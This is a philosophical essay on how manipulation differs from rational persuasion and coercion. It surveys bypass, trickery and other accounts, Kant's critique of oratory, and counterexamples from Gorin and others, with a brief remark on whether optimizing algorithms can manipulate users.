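# Manipulation and Rational Agency: Competing Accounts and the Case of Persuasive AI

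## What separates persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, feel, want or do. Philosophers agree on rather little else about it, but they usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which works by giving someone reasons and evidence she can assess for herself, and with coercion, which works by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative.

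Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) opens with a case in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has given her his reasons, but they have not persuaded her, and he is unwilling to coerce her. He could still charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the merits of the option he favors, or make her feel guilty about her own preference. He could nag, or dwell on something she fears about her choice until she is afraid enough to change her mind. He could also make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does what she planned.

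Several of these tactics have everyday names, such as the guilt trip, gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgment) and emotional blackmail (threatening to sulk). Noggle lists ten tactics and thinks each could reasonably count as manipulation, depending on the details. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, for instance, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative. The tactics seem to have little in common. Exaggeration misleads Tonya, whereas nagging wears her down and need not involve any falsehood.

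### Persuasion, coercion and rational agency

Persuasion and coercion are easier to illustrate than manipulation. *Manipulation* (Todd 2013) describes two people who try to get money from a woman named Valerie without manipulating her. Rick, a charity worker, tries to persuade her by pointing out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Cody tries to coerce her by saying "your money or your life".

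A persuader need not be neutral about the outcome. In *Autonomy*, a study of the concept in medical ethics, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) imagine a doctor who thinks her patient should not have back surgery. She sets out the evidence on surgery and physical therapy, explains the possible side effects, and reminds him that his pain tends to come and go. He decides against the operation, as she hoped. This is persuasion because she gave a balanced account of the facts she considered relevant and left him to weigh them.

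Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical from volitional coercion. Physical coercion acts on the body, as when someone pushes or imprisons another person. Volitional coercion puts a person in a situation where she must act to avoid harm, and it usually works through threats. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, while an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she agrees. Many theorists hold that only threats coerce. Weak threats fall short of coercion as defined above. DeGrazia and Millum note that "I'll spill water on your shoes" is a threat, but most people could easily ignore it.

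Rational agency is a person's capacity to weigh reasons and to believe, choose and act on them. Autonomy, or self-rule, requires more. On DeGrazia and Millum's analysis, a person acts autonomously when she acts intentionally, understands well enough what she is doing, is sufficiently free of controlling influences, and decides (or could have decided) in light of her own values. Valerie's encounter with Cody shows the difference. She exercises her rational agency when she weighs her money against her life and hands over the money. Cody depends on that capacity, since his threat could not move someone unable to understand it. He takes away her control over the choice, and so her autonomy, without damaging her ability to reason. Whether manipulation damages that ability is one of the main disagreements among accounts of it.

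In an influential 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King classed more or less everything between persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and bioethicists widely adopted their scheme. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that this category is far too broad. A professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture would be manipulating her students, and so would a husband who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a hard day. Blumenthal-Barby would instead call this middle ground "nonargumentative influence", which leaves open whether a given instance is wrong. Anyone who keeps the word "manipulation" needs to define it by more than its difference from persuasion and coercion.

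In the debate about free will, "manipulation" often means the wholesale reprogramming of a mind, a use that lies outside this dispute. In Todd's example, neuroscientists plant a chip in a man's brain and use it to give him desires by remote control. Philosophers use such cases to argue that nobody could act freely if past events and the laws of nature fixed everything people do. Irving's tactics, by contrast, leave Tonya with her own mind and a choice to make.

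People also speak of manipulating a situation. Joel Rudinow described a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer to take him to the hospital by pretending he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. The man deceives the officer, but he gets past the psychiatrist by using rules he knows she must follow. Theories of manipulation mostly concern what happened to the officer. The two kinds of manipulation can overlap, though. Irving's threat to sulk both changes Tonya's options and plays on her feelings.

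### The identification question and the evaluation question

A theory of manipulation has to answer two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is whether, when and why manipulation is wrong. Noggle organizes the field around these questions, and Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, likewise holds that any theory should settle both what "manipulation" means and what its moral status is.

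An act can be manipulative without being wrong. In a variation on the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator trying to learn where it is. If he plays on her emotions until she tells him, he has manipulated her, but most people would think he was right to do it.

The definition of manipulation and the moral claims made about it constrain each other. If someone defines manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and holds that it is always wrong, they must conclude that people may influence each other only by argument or, where it is justified, by coercion. Few people would accept that, so either the definition or the moral claim has to change.

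### Four cases

The examples that follow differ in ways that matter to the competing accounts.

- **Iago and Othello.** In Shakespeare's play, Iago poses as Othello's loyal friend while leading him to believe that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. He drops her handkerchief where it will feed the suspicion, and Othello ends by killing her.
- **A guilt trip.** A patient asks his doctor to transfer his records because he wants to change doctors. She sighs, looks him in the eye and tells him how bad she feels that he is ending their relationship, and he backs down. DeGrazia and Millum, who devised the case, point out that it involves no threat and no deception.
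- **A nagging teenager.** A teenager asks for a new phone again and again until a parent gives in. Everyone involved knows exactly what the teenager wants and how the nagging is supposed to get it.
- **A graphic smoking warning.** A public health agency puts vivid pictures of the effects of smoking on cigarette packs. The pictures work on fear and may tell smokers nothing new, yet they do not seem obviously manipulative.

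Iago's conduct is a clear case of manipulation. Many people would also call the guilt trip manipulative and, less confidently, the nagging. Most people would hesitate to condemn the warning, even though it has an emotional force that the doctor's balanced talk about back surgery lacks.

### The parts of an act of influence

Any attempt to influence someone has an aim, a means, a limit to what the target can see, a route through the target's mind and a result. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago aims to ruin Othello. He chooses hints and a planted handkerchief, among other means, because they will work on this particular man. Othello notices the hints but mistakes them for a friend's reluctant honesty. The plot works partly through his jealousy and partly through his reasoning, since he draws conclusions from the evidence in front of him. As a result, he forms a false belief, feels a violent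 emotion and chooses to kill.

Each main account treats one of these parts as the distinguishing feature of manipulation. Several use the idea of a faulty mental state, meaning one that falls short of the standard for its kind, such as a false belief or an excessive fear.

| Account | Core claim | Part it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass account | Manipulation influences people by a route that goes around their reasoning | The route through the mind |
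| Trickery account | Manipulation gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention | The resulting state |
| Mistake account | Manipulation induces a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a weak-willed choice under pressure | The resulting state or choice |
| Reason-tracking account | Manipulation is influence whose use does not depend on whether the target has good reason to comply | The choice of means |
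| Carelessness account | A manipulator disregards whether the chosen means reveals reasons to the target | The choice of means |
| Hidden-influence account | The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it | What the target can see |

No account in the table relies on the influencer's aim alone, but the aim is often an extra condition. In Noggle's 1996 version of the trickery account, the manipulator must be trying to make the target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant ideals, so someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith isn't manipulating anyone. Pressure is a feature of the means of influence. It makes refusing unpleasant without amounting to coercion, as nagging and sulking do. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

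Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that accounts of manipulation also differ over who falls short of a standard. On Noggle's 1996 view, the target falls short, because the manipulator leads them into error. On the carelessness account, which Klenk defends, the manipulator falls short by ignoring a standard for how people ought to influence one another.

The table leaves out harm to the target, and Jongepier and Klenk give good grounds for doing so. Coercion usually harms people too, so harm does not distinguish it from manipulation. Some apparently manipulative influence is also meant to benefit its target. This is often the purpose of a nudge, which steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any or adding significant costs.

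### Five tests for a defensible line

A defensible account of the difference between persuasion and manipulation should classify the clear cases correctly and not count harmless influence as manipulation. It should also explain why the difference matters, rely on evidence that people can get, and apply to influence by nonhumans.

Philosophers usually test a definition of manipulation by looking for cases it gets wrong. This method relies on intuitions, which Jongepier and Klenk warn may be peculiar to philosophers from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. That is a reason to give some cases more weight than others. An account fails if it cannot count Iago as a manipulator, while excluding the nagging teenager is a weakness that a strong theory might survive, since people who call nagging manipulation could be speaking loosely. The boundary of manipulation also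 doesn't have to be sharp. Jongepier and Klenk borrow the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell's comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though no exact definition settles what counts as one.

Harmless influence is hard to explain on any account that treats everything except argument as suspect. In Todd's example, Jones wears cologne on a date. He hopes that his date will feel attracted to him, not that she will reflect on his choice of scent, yet few people would call this manipulation. Todd suggests that this is because Jones isn't using any special knowledge of her psychology, or because cologne is within the accepted rules of dating, so she could have expected it. These two explanations would lead to different conclusions about a man who had found out which scent reminds her of someone she loved, because he would be using special knowledge of her psychology while still doing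 something the rules of dating allow.

The philosopher Allen Wood argues against defining manipulation as wrongful influence, the way murder is defined as wrongful homicide, because the word "manipulation" then can't explain what is wrong with an influence. If someone asks what is wrong with a social media platform and is told that it manipulates its users, under this definition she learns only that it influences them wrongly, without learning what makes that influence wrong. A useful account picks out some feature, such as deception or interference with reasoning, that people have independent grounds to object to. It can do this without condemning every instance of manipulation. Wood mentions a politician who silences a heckler by skillful manipulation instead of having security guards remove him, and who may deserve some credit for it.

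Several of the accounts are hard to apply because they depend on what people are thinking, and evidence of that is limited. Iago tells Shakespeare's audience what he wants, but he doesn't tell Othello, and a regulator or a court can't rely on such a confession either. Sometimes even the influencers don't know their own aims. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, although Joan has no conscious intention of doing that. It can be just as hard to establish what the target thinks. Blumenthal-Barby thinks that the effect of the smoking warning on autonomy depends partly on whether smokers would endorse being influenced in this way, which is hard to find out and will vary among smokers.

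Influencers that are not human pose the biggest problem for accounts of manipulation that mention intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tries different content, notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones increase some target behavior, such as purchases or time spent on a platform. It could easily settle on features that people would call manipulative if a human designer had picked them on purpose. In their *Introduction and overview of chapters* to a volume on online manipulation, Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk doubt whether it makes sense to ask who manipulated whom in such cases. Defenders of an account that requires an aim must either deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone or look for the aim in the people who built and deployed it. Defenders of an account based only on the resulting state avoid that choice, but they then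 have to explain how the algorithm differs from a stranger who gives wrong directions by mistake.

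## Kant's objection to oratory

In section 53 of *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), also known in English as the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, Immanuel Kant ranks the arts. He puts poetry first and explains why the orator's art deserves no place. Kant wrote no theory of manipulation, but in this short and rather angry passage about public speaking he runs together several ideas that later accounts of manipulation develop separately.

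### Eloquence and the orator's art

Poets and orators both play on the imagination, but in section 51 Kant distinguishes them by what they promise. A poet promises only play yet gives the understanding something to work on, while an orator announces serious business and delivers entertainment, so he "performs less than he promises". In section 53 Kant also objects that the orator borrows just enough from poetry to win people over "before they have weighed the matter", which takes away their freedom to judge. Kant rejects such oratory in court and in the pulpit, where people's rights and duties are at stake.

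Kant condemns *ars oratoria*, the orator's art, which he defines as playing on people's weaknesses for one's own purposes. In a footnote he distinguishes it from rhetoric, by which he means force and elegance of speech, and which he says belongs to fine art. He says that a beautiful poem has always given him pure delight, but that even the best speech of a Roman advocate, a parliamentary debater or a preacher has always left him with a sense of disapproval. His reason is that such speakers know how "to move men like machines" to a judgment that loses its weight once people reflect calmly. His ideal speaker is the *vir bonus dicendi peritus*, the good man skilled in speaking, who understands his subject, commands the language, has a fertile imagination and cares about what is truly good.

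Kant insists that the orator's art deserves no respect, even when its purpose is good. He thinks people should do what is right because it is right. If a preacher maneuvers his congregation into giving to the poor, they do the right thing for the wrong reason, and Kant thinks this harms their principles. The same techniques can also make vice and error look attractive, so an audience that knows about them never fully stops suspecting that it is being fooled. He also thinks the techniques are unnecessary, since a clear account with lively illustrations moves people enough. This last reason is the weakest, because it is a claim about what works on audiences and Kant offers no evidence for it. An honest advocate's loss to a showier speaker would be grounds to doubt it.

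### Conviction and persuasion

The German verb for what the orator does, *überreden*, is related to *Überredung* (persuasion), a technical term Kant had introduced nine years earlier in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. There he distinguishes persuasion from conviction (*Überzeugung*). A person is convinced when the ground of her judgment holds for anyone who has reason, and persuaded when the ground lies only in her own particular character and she mistakes it for a feature of the object. Kant's "persuasion" is therefore nearly the opposite of rational persuasion, which aims at what he calls conviction.

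A juror might think that a defendant has a guilty face only because he resembles a man who once robbed her. Her judgment feels the same as one based on evidence, so she can't tell the difference by introspection. Kant's test is to present her grounds to other people and see whether those grounds have the same effect on their reason. If the other jurors see no guilt in the face, she has reason to suspect that her judgment has what Kant calls "merely private validity". If they all agree despite the differences among them, Kant says there is a presumption, but only a presumption, that the agreement comes from the object they are judging. He adds that the test can detect persuasion but can't produce conviction.

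Kant's second check is whether the juror can trace her judgment to the robbery and explain it without mentioning anything about the defendant. If she can, she has exposed the illusion, though she may still feel drawn to it. Betting is a cruder check on how firmly someone believes something. Kant remarks that a man may turn out to be willing to bet one ducat on his conviction but not ten.

Kant's test of sharing a judgment requires people to share their grounds as well as their conclusion. Five hundred people who have just heard the same rousing speech will agree with one another, but that isn't enough to pass the test, because "Everyone around me was cheering" would not move someone who had stayed at home. The test fails where the speaker exploits a weakness that all human beings have, because the person at home has it too. Kant concedes that the causes of some illusions are "inherent in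 our nature", and for those only the second check is of much use.

Kant scholars disagree about what sort of state persuasion is. On the usual reading, it is a firm belief whose holder wrongly thinks she has sufficient objective grounds. Gava, in *Kant on Conviction and Persuasion*, finds this too narrow, because someone can also overrate the evidence for a tentative opinion. He takes persuasion to be any judgment based on a wrong evaluation of one's own grounds, and conviction to be a firm judgment based on a correct evaluation. If Gava is right, an orator can persuade a juror in Kant's sense without making her certain, for example by leading her to think that guilt is fairly likely on grounds that don't support that estimate.

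Gava also points out that Kant allows for a practical kind of conviction, such as moral belief in God, which rests on a person's own ends and has only private validity. The test of sharing therefore applies only to judgments presented as resting on objective grounds, which is how advocates and politicians usually present theirs.

### Hearers as mere means

Kant's formula of humanity, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), gives a reason to object to the orator. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, never merely as a means but always also as an end. The formula still allows people to use one another as means, as a passenger uses a bus driver without wronging him.

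One example Kant uses to explain the formula in the *Groundwork* is a lying promise. Someone borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't. Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly assent to my mode of acting towards him", and so cannot share the end of the action. One natural explanation is that the plan works only as long as the lender doesn't know about it. Philosophers who build on Kant's remark defend consent-based readings of "mere means".

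Kant does not cite the formula in section 53, but it easily connects to his objection to oratory. An orator who wants a verdict before his hearers have thought about it treats their judgment as an obstacle. He needs them not to reason yet, whereas Cody, the robber, relied on Valerie's ability to reason. Recent philosophers, including Massimo Renzo, have used Kantian premises to explain why manipulation wrongs people.

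### Four complaints in one

Kant's orator does at least four objectionable things. He gets a verdict before his hearers have weighed the matter, which is close to manipulation as modern bypass accounts describe it. He exploits their weaknesses. He deludes them, in Kant's words, "by means of a fair semblance". And he leaves them without a free judgment of their own.

These features often occur together, but not always. A forger may deceive a careful judge with a perfect forgery, even though the judge weighs the document at length and shows no weakness in accepting it. The doctor who made her patient feel guilty about leaving exploited his soft heart without deceiving him. Someone who shouts "Duck!" helps another person by making him react before he has weighed anything. A man who has not slept for two nights may have lost much of his ability to judge freely, although nobody has tried to influence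 him. Kant did not need to say which feature was fundamental, because the speaker he had in mind displayed all of them, but a theory of manipulation has to account for cases where only one or two are present.

### One speech given twice

Suppose an engineer has found cracks in two of the six piers of a town's only bridge, and the town has to vote on closing it for repairs. She writes a ten-minute speech in which every sentence is true. She reads it in the council chamber on Monday, hands out her measurements and answers questions. The town votes on Thursday.

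Suppose the mayor, who wants the same result, reads the same speech at a torchlit rally instead. He lowers his voice when he reaches the sentence about the school bus that crosses every morning. A drummer plays during the last paragraph, and the mayor calls for a show of hands while people are still cheering.

Both speakers have a good aim, and neither says anything false. Both mention the school bus. In the engineer's speech it is what Kant calls a lively illustration, because it helps people understand her figures about weight. The mayor uses the same sentence to hush the audience. He relies on fear and on people's reluctance to be the only one with a hand down, and he takes the vote before anyone has time to think about the cost of closing the bridge.

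Kant's test of sharing can be applied the morning after the rally, when a woman who was there tells a cousin who wasn't why the bridge should close. If she can tell him about the cracks, and he gives them the same weight she did, she probably has a conviction. If she can report only that the whole square was roaring, she was persuaded.

Some of the mayor's hearers will pass this test, because the speech did contain the facts. The mayor is still open to criticism for asking for their votes without waiting to see whether they had weighed anything. A man who dozed through the engineer's talk may vote her way because he likes her voice. He is persuaded, though she did nothing wrong. The distinction in the *Critique of Pure Reason* applies to the hearer's state, while the complaint in section 53 is mainly about the speaker's means, so the two can give different results for the same speech.

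The example also raises a difficulty for Kant's remark that the orator's judgments lose their weight on calm reflection. The conclusion that the bridge should close will keep its weight because it is correct, though the cheering will lose its weight as a reason to believe it. Kant's remark can cover true speeches only if it concerns the grounds on which people judged, not the truth of their conclusions.

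### How much speech Kant condemns

Many historians have misread Kant as an enemy of rhetoric in general. In the footnote to section 53, he uses the word "rhetoric" for the eloquence he admires. Pasquarè (2020), in *Toward a reassessment of Kant's notion of rhetoric*, calls the historians' reading a misconception and cites a history of rhetoric by George Kennedy, whose only sentence on Kant says that he dismissed rhetoric as worthy of no respect. Scholars still disagree about what exactly the orator does wrong, and therefore about how many other speakers do it too.

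Leeten (2019) argues in *Kant and the Problem of "True Eloquence"* that Kant's target was the rhetoric that German schools and universities taught in his time. Its leading figure was Johann Christoph Gottsched, a professor at Leipzig whose handbook went through five editions between 1736 and 1759. One of his followers held a chair of rhetoric at Königsberg, where Kant studied. Gottsched distinguished "false eloquence", which relies on illusory reasons, from "true eloquence", which relies on sound ones, and he required the orator to have good intentions. Leeten thinks Kant was answering this proposal when he refused to respect the orator's art, however well-intentioned.

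Part of the evidence is that Gottsched and Kant both mistakenly credit the phrase *vir bonus dicendi peritus* to Cicero, when it comes from Cato. This shared mistake may show only that Kant had learned his rhetoric from textbooks in Gottsched's tradition. The match between Gottsched's "good intentions" and Kant's refusal to accept them as an excuse is better evidence.

On Leeten's reading, Kant's condemnation is very broad. Any system of rules for effective speech treats language as a tool for changing other people's minds, and good intentions don't make that acceptable. A speaker may move people only through a cultivated moral character that shows in how he talks, and he can only hope that it works. Leeten acknowledges that nearly every speaker has some idea of what effect her words will have, which makes speech without any instrumental purpose hard to imagine. He may well be right about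 Kant. But on this view the engineer would be at fault along with the mayor if she had prepared for Monday with a textbook on how to hold a council's attention, so Kant's objection is not much use for telling persuasion from manipulation.

Lemos (2025), in *Kant on the Deceitful Art of Rhetoric*, argues that the orator's fault is the false promise Kant describes in section 51. The orator promises to engage his hearers' understanding but gives them an entertaining play of imagination instead. Lemos treats this as a lying promise in the sense of the *Groundwork*, one that uses the audience merely as means. This explains why Kant compares the orator with the poet, who also plays with appearances but makes no such promise. It also explains how a speech can deceive when every sentence in it is true, as the mayor's does if he has billed his rally as a report on the bridge.

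If the orator's posters promised torches, drums and a speech that would make people cry, though, it is less clear what he has falsely promised. He would still be playing on people's weaknesses, and Kant condemns that in his footnote without mentioning a promise. So Lemos's account covers much of what Kant says, but probably not all of it.

### Vivid examples and legitimate rhetoric

Kant himself recommended teaching morality through stories. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he proposes telling a ten-year-old boy about an honest man whom powerful people want to enlist in slandering an innocent person, such as Anne Boleyn. They offer him gifts and high rank, and he refuses. Then his friends threaten to drop him, his relatives to disinherit him, and his prince to take his freedom and his life. Kant expects the boy to go from approval to admiration and finally to a lively wish to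 be such a man. The story works on the boy's feelings, and Kant builds up the pressure skillfully. But he presents it as a case for the boy to judge, and he wants to know whether the boy will reach the verdict without the teacher's direction.

Cases like this are the basis for a more generous reading. In *Kant and the Promise of Rhetoric*, Stroud argues that Kant gives examples, religious narratives and symbols a vital role in moral improvement, and that they can move people without infringing their autonomy. Stroud calls this "educative rhetoric". On his view, an example gives the listener an occasion to form a moral disposition but doesn't produce it in her, and the speaker must not conceal his aim. *Kant and the Moral Challenges of Rhetoric* (2025) adds that a vivid presentation can make clear to a listener what she already knows.

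In *Kant, rhetoric, and paideia*, Serck-Hanssen goes further and defends a use of illusion. The moon looks larger near the horizon even to people who know it isn't, and they make an error only if they believe what they see. In the same way, a good speaker can make an invented case feel as if it were happening in front of the audience, including a struggle of conscience that nobody could observe in real life. The audience feels the presence of morality and begins to reason about it. The orator Kant condemns also wants his audience to accept his picture as true without examining it.

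The reviewer of Stroud's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews fairly objects that most of Kant's writing on education concerns children, who depend on others for guidance, and that a method that respects a ten-year-old may not respect an adult. The reviewer is also unsure that skillful speech promotes morality any better than plain, frank speech. Still, Stroud's reading fits Kant's explicit approval of lively illustrations, and it distinguishes the engineer's use of the school bus from the mayor's. The engineer can say openly why she mentions the bus, and her audience can check the picture against her figures.

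A different objection is that Kant asks too much of public debate. *The Rhetoric of Deliberation*, a paper on Kantian theories of democracy, points out that from a Kantian perspective both emotion and reliance on other people's testimony threaten a person's self-rule. The paper follows Aristotle in arguing that public deliberation can't and shouldn't do without either, and that both are compatible with Enlightenment values. In the town with the cracked bridge, hardly anyone can inspect a pier, so the voters have to decide whether to trust the engineer. If her talk frightens them, their fear fits the danger, so the mayor's fault can't simply be that he frightened people.

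## Manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning

Kant complained that the orator wins people over before they have weighed the matter. Philosophers who hold a bypass account generalize this complaint. They count an influence on someone's decision as persuasion if it works through her reasoning and as manipulation if it bypasses her reasoning, regardless of what she ends up believing or whether the influencer meant well.

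"Bypass" is usually paired with "subvert". Lawrence Stern wrote in 1974 of "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities", and Cohen thinks this pair of verbs is still the most popular account of what sets manipulation apart. Bypassing someone's rational capacities means not engaging them at all, while subverting them means engaging them but making them work badly. Cohen grants that the formula, though crude, fits a surprising range of conduct. It covers tactics as different as naming a high asking price to draw the buyer's offer up toward it and whispering messages to a man who is falling asleep, neither of which gives the target a reason.

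In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) suspects that the account also draws support from a quick moral argument: manipulation is wrong, giving someone good reasons is not, and so nobody can manipulate a person by giving her good reasons. The conclusion follows only if giving good reasons is never wrong, and Gorin argues that it sometimes is.

He first describes the rational capacities, which enable people to revise their beliefs in line with basic logic, compare options in light of their beliefs, values and preferences, adjust those attitudes when they learn something new, and act on their judgment about what they have most reason to do. "Bypassing reasoning" could mean that an influence uses none of these capacities, that it works on motives the target doesn't know she has, or that it adds something non-rational to her deliberation.

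### No deliberation at all

The strict reading fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message to drink Coke sends an audience to the drinks counter without their thinking about it. Hypnosis and conditioning are the other standard examples. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, Skinner never considered whether the hallway was a good place to lecture from. But in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle warns that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate how well such techniques work.

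Gorin borrows a purer case from Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a scholar into working harder. Like the chip in Todd's example, this case belongs to the debate about free will.

Very little everyday influence bypasses reasoning completely. Othello demands proof and draws conclusions from a handkerchief. The patient who decides to stay with his doctor has thought about how bad she feels. The parent of the nagging teenager compares the price of a phone with another month of nagging, and smokers can think about the picture on the packet for as long as they like. On the strict reading, then, none of these four influences is manipulation. That is the right result for the smoking warning, but any account must count Iago as a manipulator, so the strict reading fails. Noggle likewise concludes that the strict reading would not count Irving's ten tactics as manipulation,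 since none of them completely shuts out Tonya's deliberation.

### Motives the target does not know she has

Eric Cave distinguishes a person's concerns, the things she consciously favors, from her unconscious motives. He calls it "motive manipulation" when someone influences her by engaging an unconscious motive. In his example, a man has grudgingly agreed to go with a friend to the opening of a play. Halfway to the theater, he stirs up her unconscious compulsion to check the stove. She turns back, and they miss the play, as he intended.

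Cave's definition also covers conditioning and what he calls "quasi-hypnotic techniques", but he does not claim that all manipulation works through unconscious motives. He is right not to, because the patient presumably knows that he hates hurting people, and the parent certainly knows that she wants some peace. Iago may play on insecurities that Othello has never admitted to himself, but Othello knows he is jealous. The smoking warning appeals to a fear of illness that most smokers know they have, so it again counts as innocent.

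A full definition based on Cave's idea would also have trouble with Jones, who wore cologne on his date. It would imply that he manipulated her if the scent works through desires she is not conscious of. The hidden-influence account develops the idea differently, by focusing on whether she notices the influence at all.

### Non-rational input into deliberation

On the loosest reading, the target does deliberate, but something other than a reason affects the result. Noggle connects this reading with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's claim that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

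This reading fits the clear cases much better. Iago feeds Othello's jealousy until it distorts how Othello sees everything else. The doctor's sigh gives her patient no information about whether he would be better off with someone new. The teenager's tenth request contains no argument that the first didn't.

Nagging fits Raz's sentence less well than it fits the loose reading, however, because it does interfere with options. Once the nagging starts, refusing means putting up with more of it. A parent who decides that a quiet house is worth the cost of a phone may be reasoning well, in which case nothing has perverted her decision.

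The loose reading gets the smoking warning wrong. It implies that if the picture frightens a smoker into quitting without telling him anything new, the health agency has manipulated him, because the fright is a non-rational input.

### Why adjusting the reading does not help

Noggle points out that much moral persuasion is non-rational in the same way as the smoking warning. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks another person to imagine being treated the way they are about to treat someone else. Often this gives the person no new facts, only a feeling for what the act would be like. It is hard to believe that every such appeal is manipulative.

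Dressing well for an interview is a more everyday example. The applicant wears a good suit to make an impression, even though wearing it once is very poor evidence of what she is like on an ordinary day. Cohen adds that wearing whatever she felt like that morning would be silly and might even be disrespectful. He makes the same point about smiling at a clerk in the hope of better service.

Cohen extends the objection to tone of voice. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer, and the listener works out which from the speaker's tone and manner. Listeners can't assess tone for validity as they could an argument. If every influence of this kind bypasses reason, and bypassing reason is manipulation, then all spoken language is manipulative. A defender could reply that listeners do reason about tone when they infer what the speaker means. Cohen allows that a suitable philosophy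 of language might rescue the account this way, but the account would then need a further theory of which signals are legitimate, which the idea of bypassing reason doesn't provide.

One response is to accept these results and use "manipulation" as a morally neutral word. The applicant then manipulates the interviewer but does nothing wrong. Noggle objects that people would still want to know what separates harmless manipulation from the kind they have reason to complain about.

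A more promising response is to stop treating emotion as the opposite of reason. Fear of lung cancer is a fitting response to smoking, so appealing to that fear could count as rational persuasion, as could appealing to the sympathy that the Golden Rule arouses. The guilt trip would still be manipulation, because a patient who changes doctors has done nothing to feel guilty about.

These verdicts are plausible, but they no longer depend on the route of the influence. The warning and the guilt trip both arouse an emotion that then affects a decision. They differ in whether the emotion fits the situation, which has to be judged separately for each appeal. The bypass account was meant to provide a way to tell which appeals to emotion are manipulative. Once its defenders count fitting emotions as rational, they have to answer that question some other way before they can apply the account.

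### The candidate who quotes Scripture

Gorin offers the opposite kind of counterexample, a case of manipulation that works through the target's reasoning. In the case, which he calls Election, a candidate for president of the United States cannot win without substantial support from religious conservatives, so he regularly invokes Scripture at public appearances while arguing for his platform. The candidate is very skeptical about the existence of God, the truth of Scripture and the rest of what these voters believe. Gorin thinks it plausible that the candidate has manipulated some of them if his religious language goes a long way toward explaining why they vote for him.

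The plan requires the voters to reason. They have to notice the biblical references, infer that the candidate shares their faith, and conclude that he therefore deserves their vote. Each step is reasonable given what they value. Gorin observes that the candidate would have had no reason to quote the Bible if he had believed these voters incapable of drawing such inferences. Unlike a subliminal message, this strategy would fail on an audience that couldn't reason.

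So the case is a counterexample to the claim that manipulation always bypasses the rational capacities. The voters were missing an important fact, but that doesn't mean their reasoning was bypassed. A careful judge who accepts a perfect forgery is missing one too, and nobody would say that the forger bypassed his reasoning, since the forger only gave him false evidence to reason from.

### Subverted instead of bypassed

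Gorin expects defenders of the account to concede that the candidate engaged the voters' reasoning and so did not bypass it. They might still say that he subverted it, which is the other verb Stern uses. Gorin tests this reply with three definitions of "subvert", each meant to fix the one before.

The simplest way to bypass reasoning is active interference, producing mental states that stop the rational capacities from working properly. The man who stirs up his friend's compulsion about the stove does this. So do officials who frighten the public through a compliant media before pushing a bill that will increase their power. But a manipulator can also exploit a flaw already present in the target's mind, without inducing any state that disables her thinking. Gorin imagines a very ill patient of ninety who is adamant that she should have a scarce treatment. Her doctor doesn't want to give it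 to her, and doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. Instead of telling her that 90 percent of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10 percent do not, and she decides that it is too risky.

On Gorin's next definition, the rational capacities exist to help a person achieve her own ends, given her own beliefs and values, and subverting them means keeping them from doing so. The doctor now counts as a manipulator, because his patient wanted every chance of better health and he led her away from one. Gorin argues that this definition is still too narrow, using the example of two cousins. Jacques has concluded after long reflection that life would not be worth living if God did not exist, but he believes that God does exist. James, who stands to inherit Jacques's money, finds the most powerful arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and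 kills himself. His reasoning served his own ends, given his convictions, so under this definition James did not subvert it.

The obvious repair is to say that reasoning should guide people toward what they really have reason to do, whatever they currently believe. Jacques was wrong to think that a godless life is worthless, and James exploited the error. Gorin has two cases against this wider definition:

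- **The undelivered lie.** A man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win her trust, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if she later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along.
- **The climate candidate.** A presidential candidate named Green cares only about global warming. She adopts the most popular position on every other issue, argues for it persuasively and wins, mostly with the votes of people who oppose her environmental policies. Gorin stipulates that the popular positions are also the correct ones.

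Neither case is decisive. One could say that the man with the lie was only preparing to manipulate his friend and had not yet done so. Green's voters had reason to care how much the climate mattered to her, so by playing this down she arguably did keep their reasoning from guiding them well. In a more ordinary example from Breakey (2023), Anna gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes, and deliberately withholds facts that she expects would mislead him. Breakey argues that this is manipulation too, although Anna thinks she is helping Bob reach the truth.

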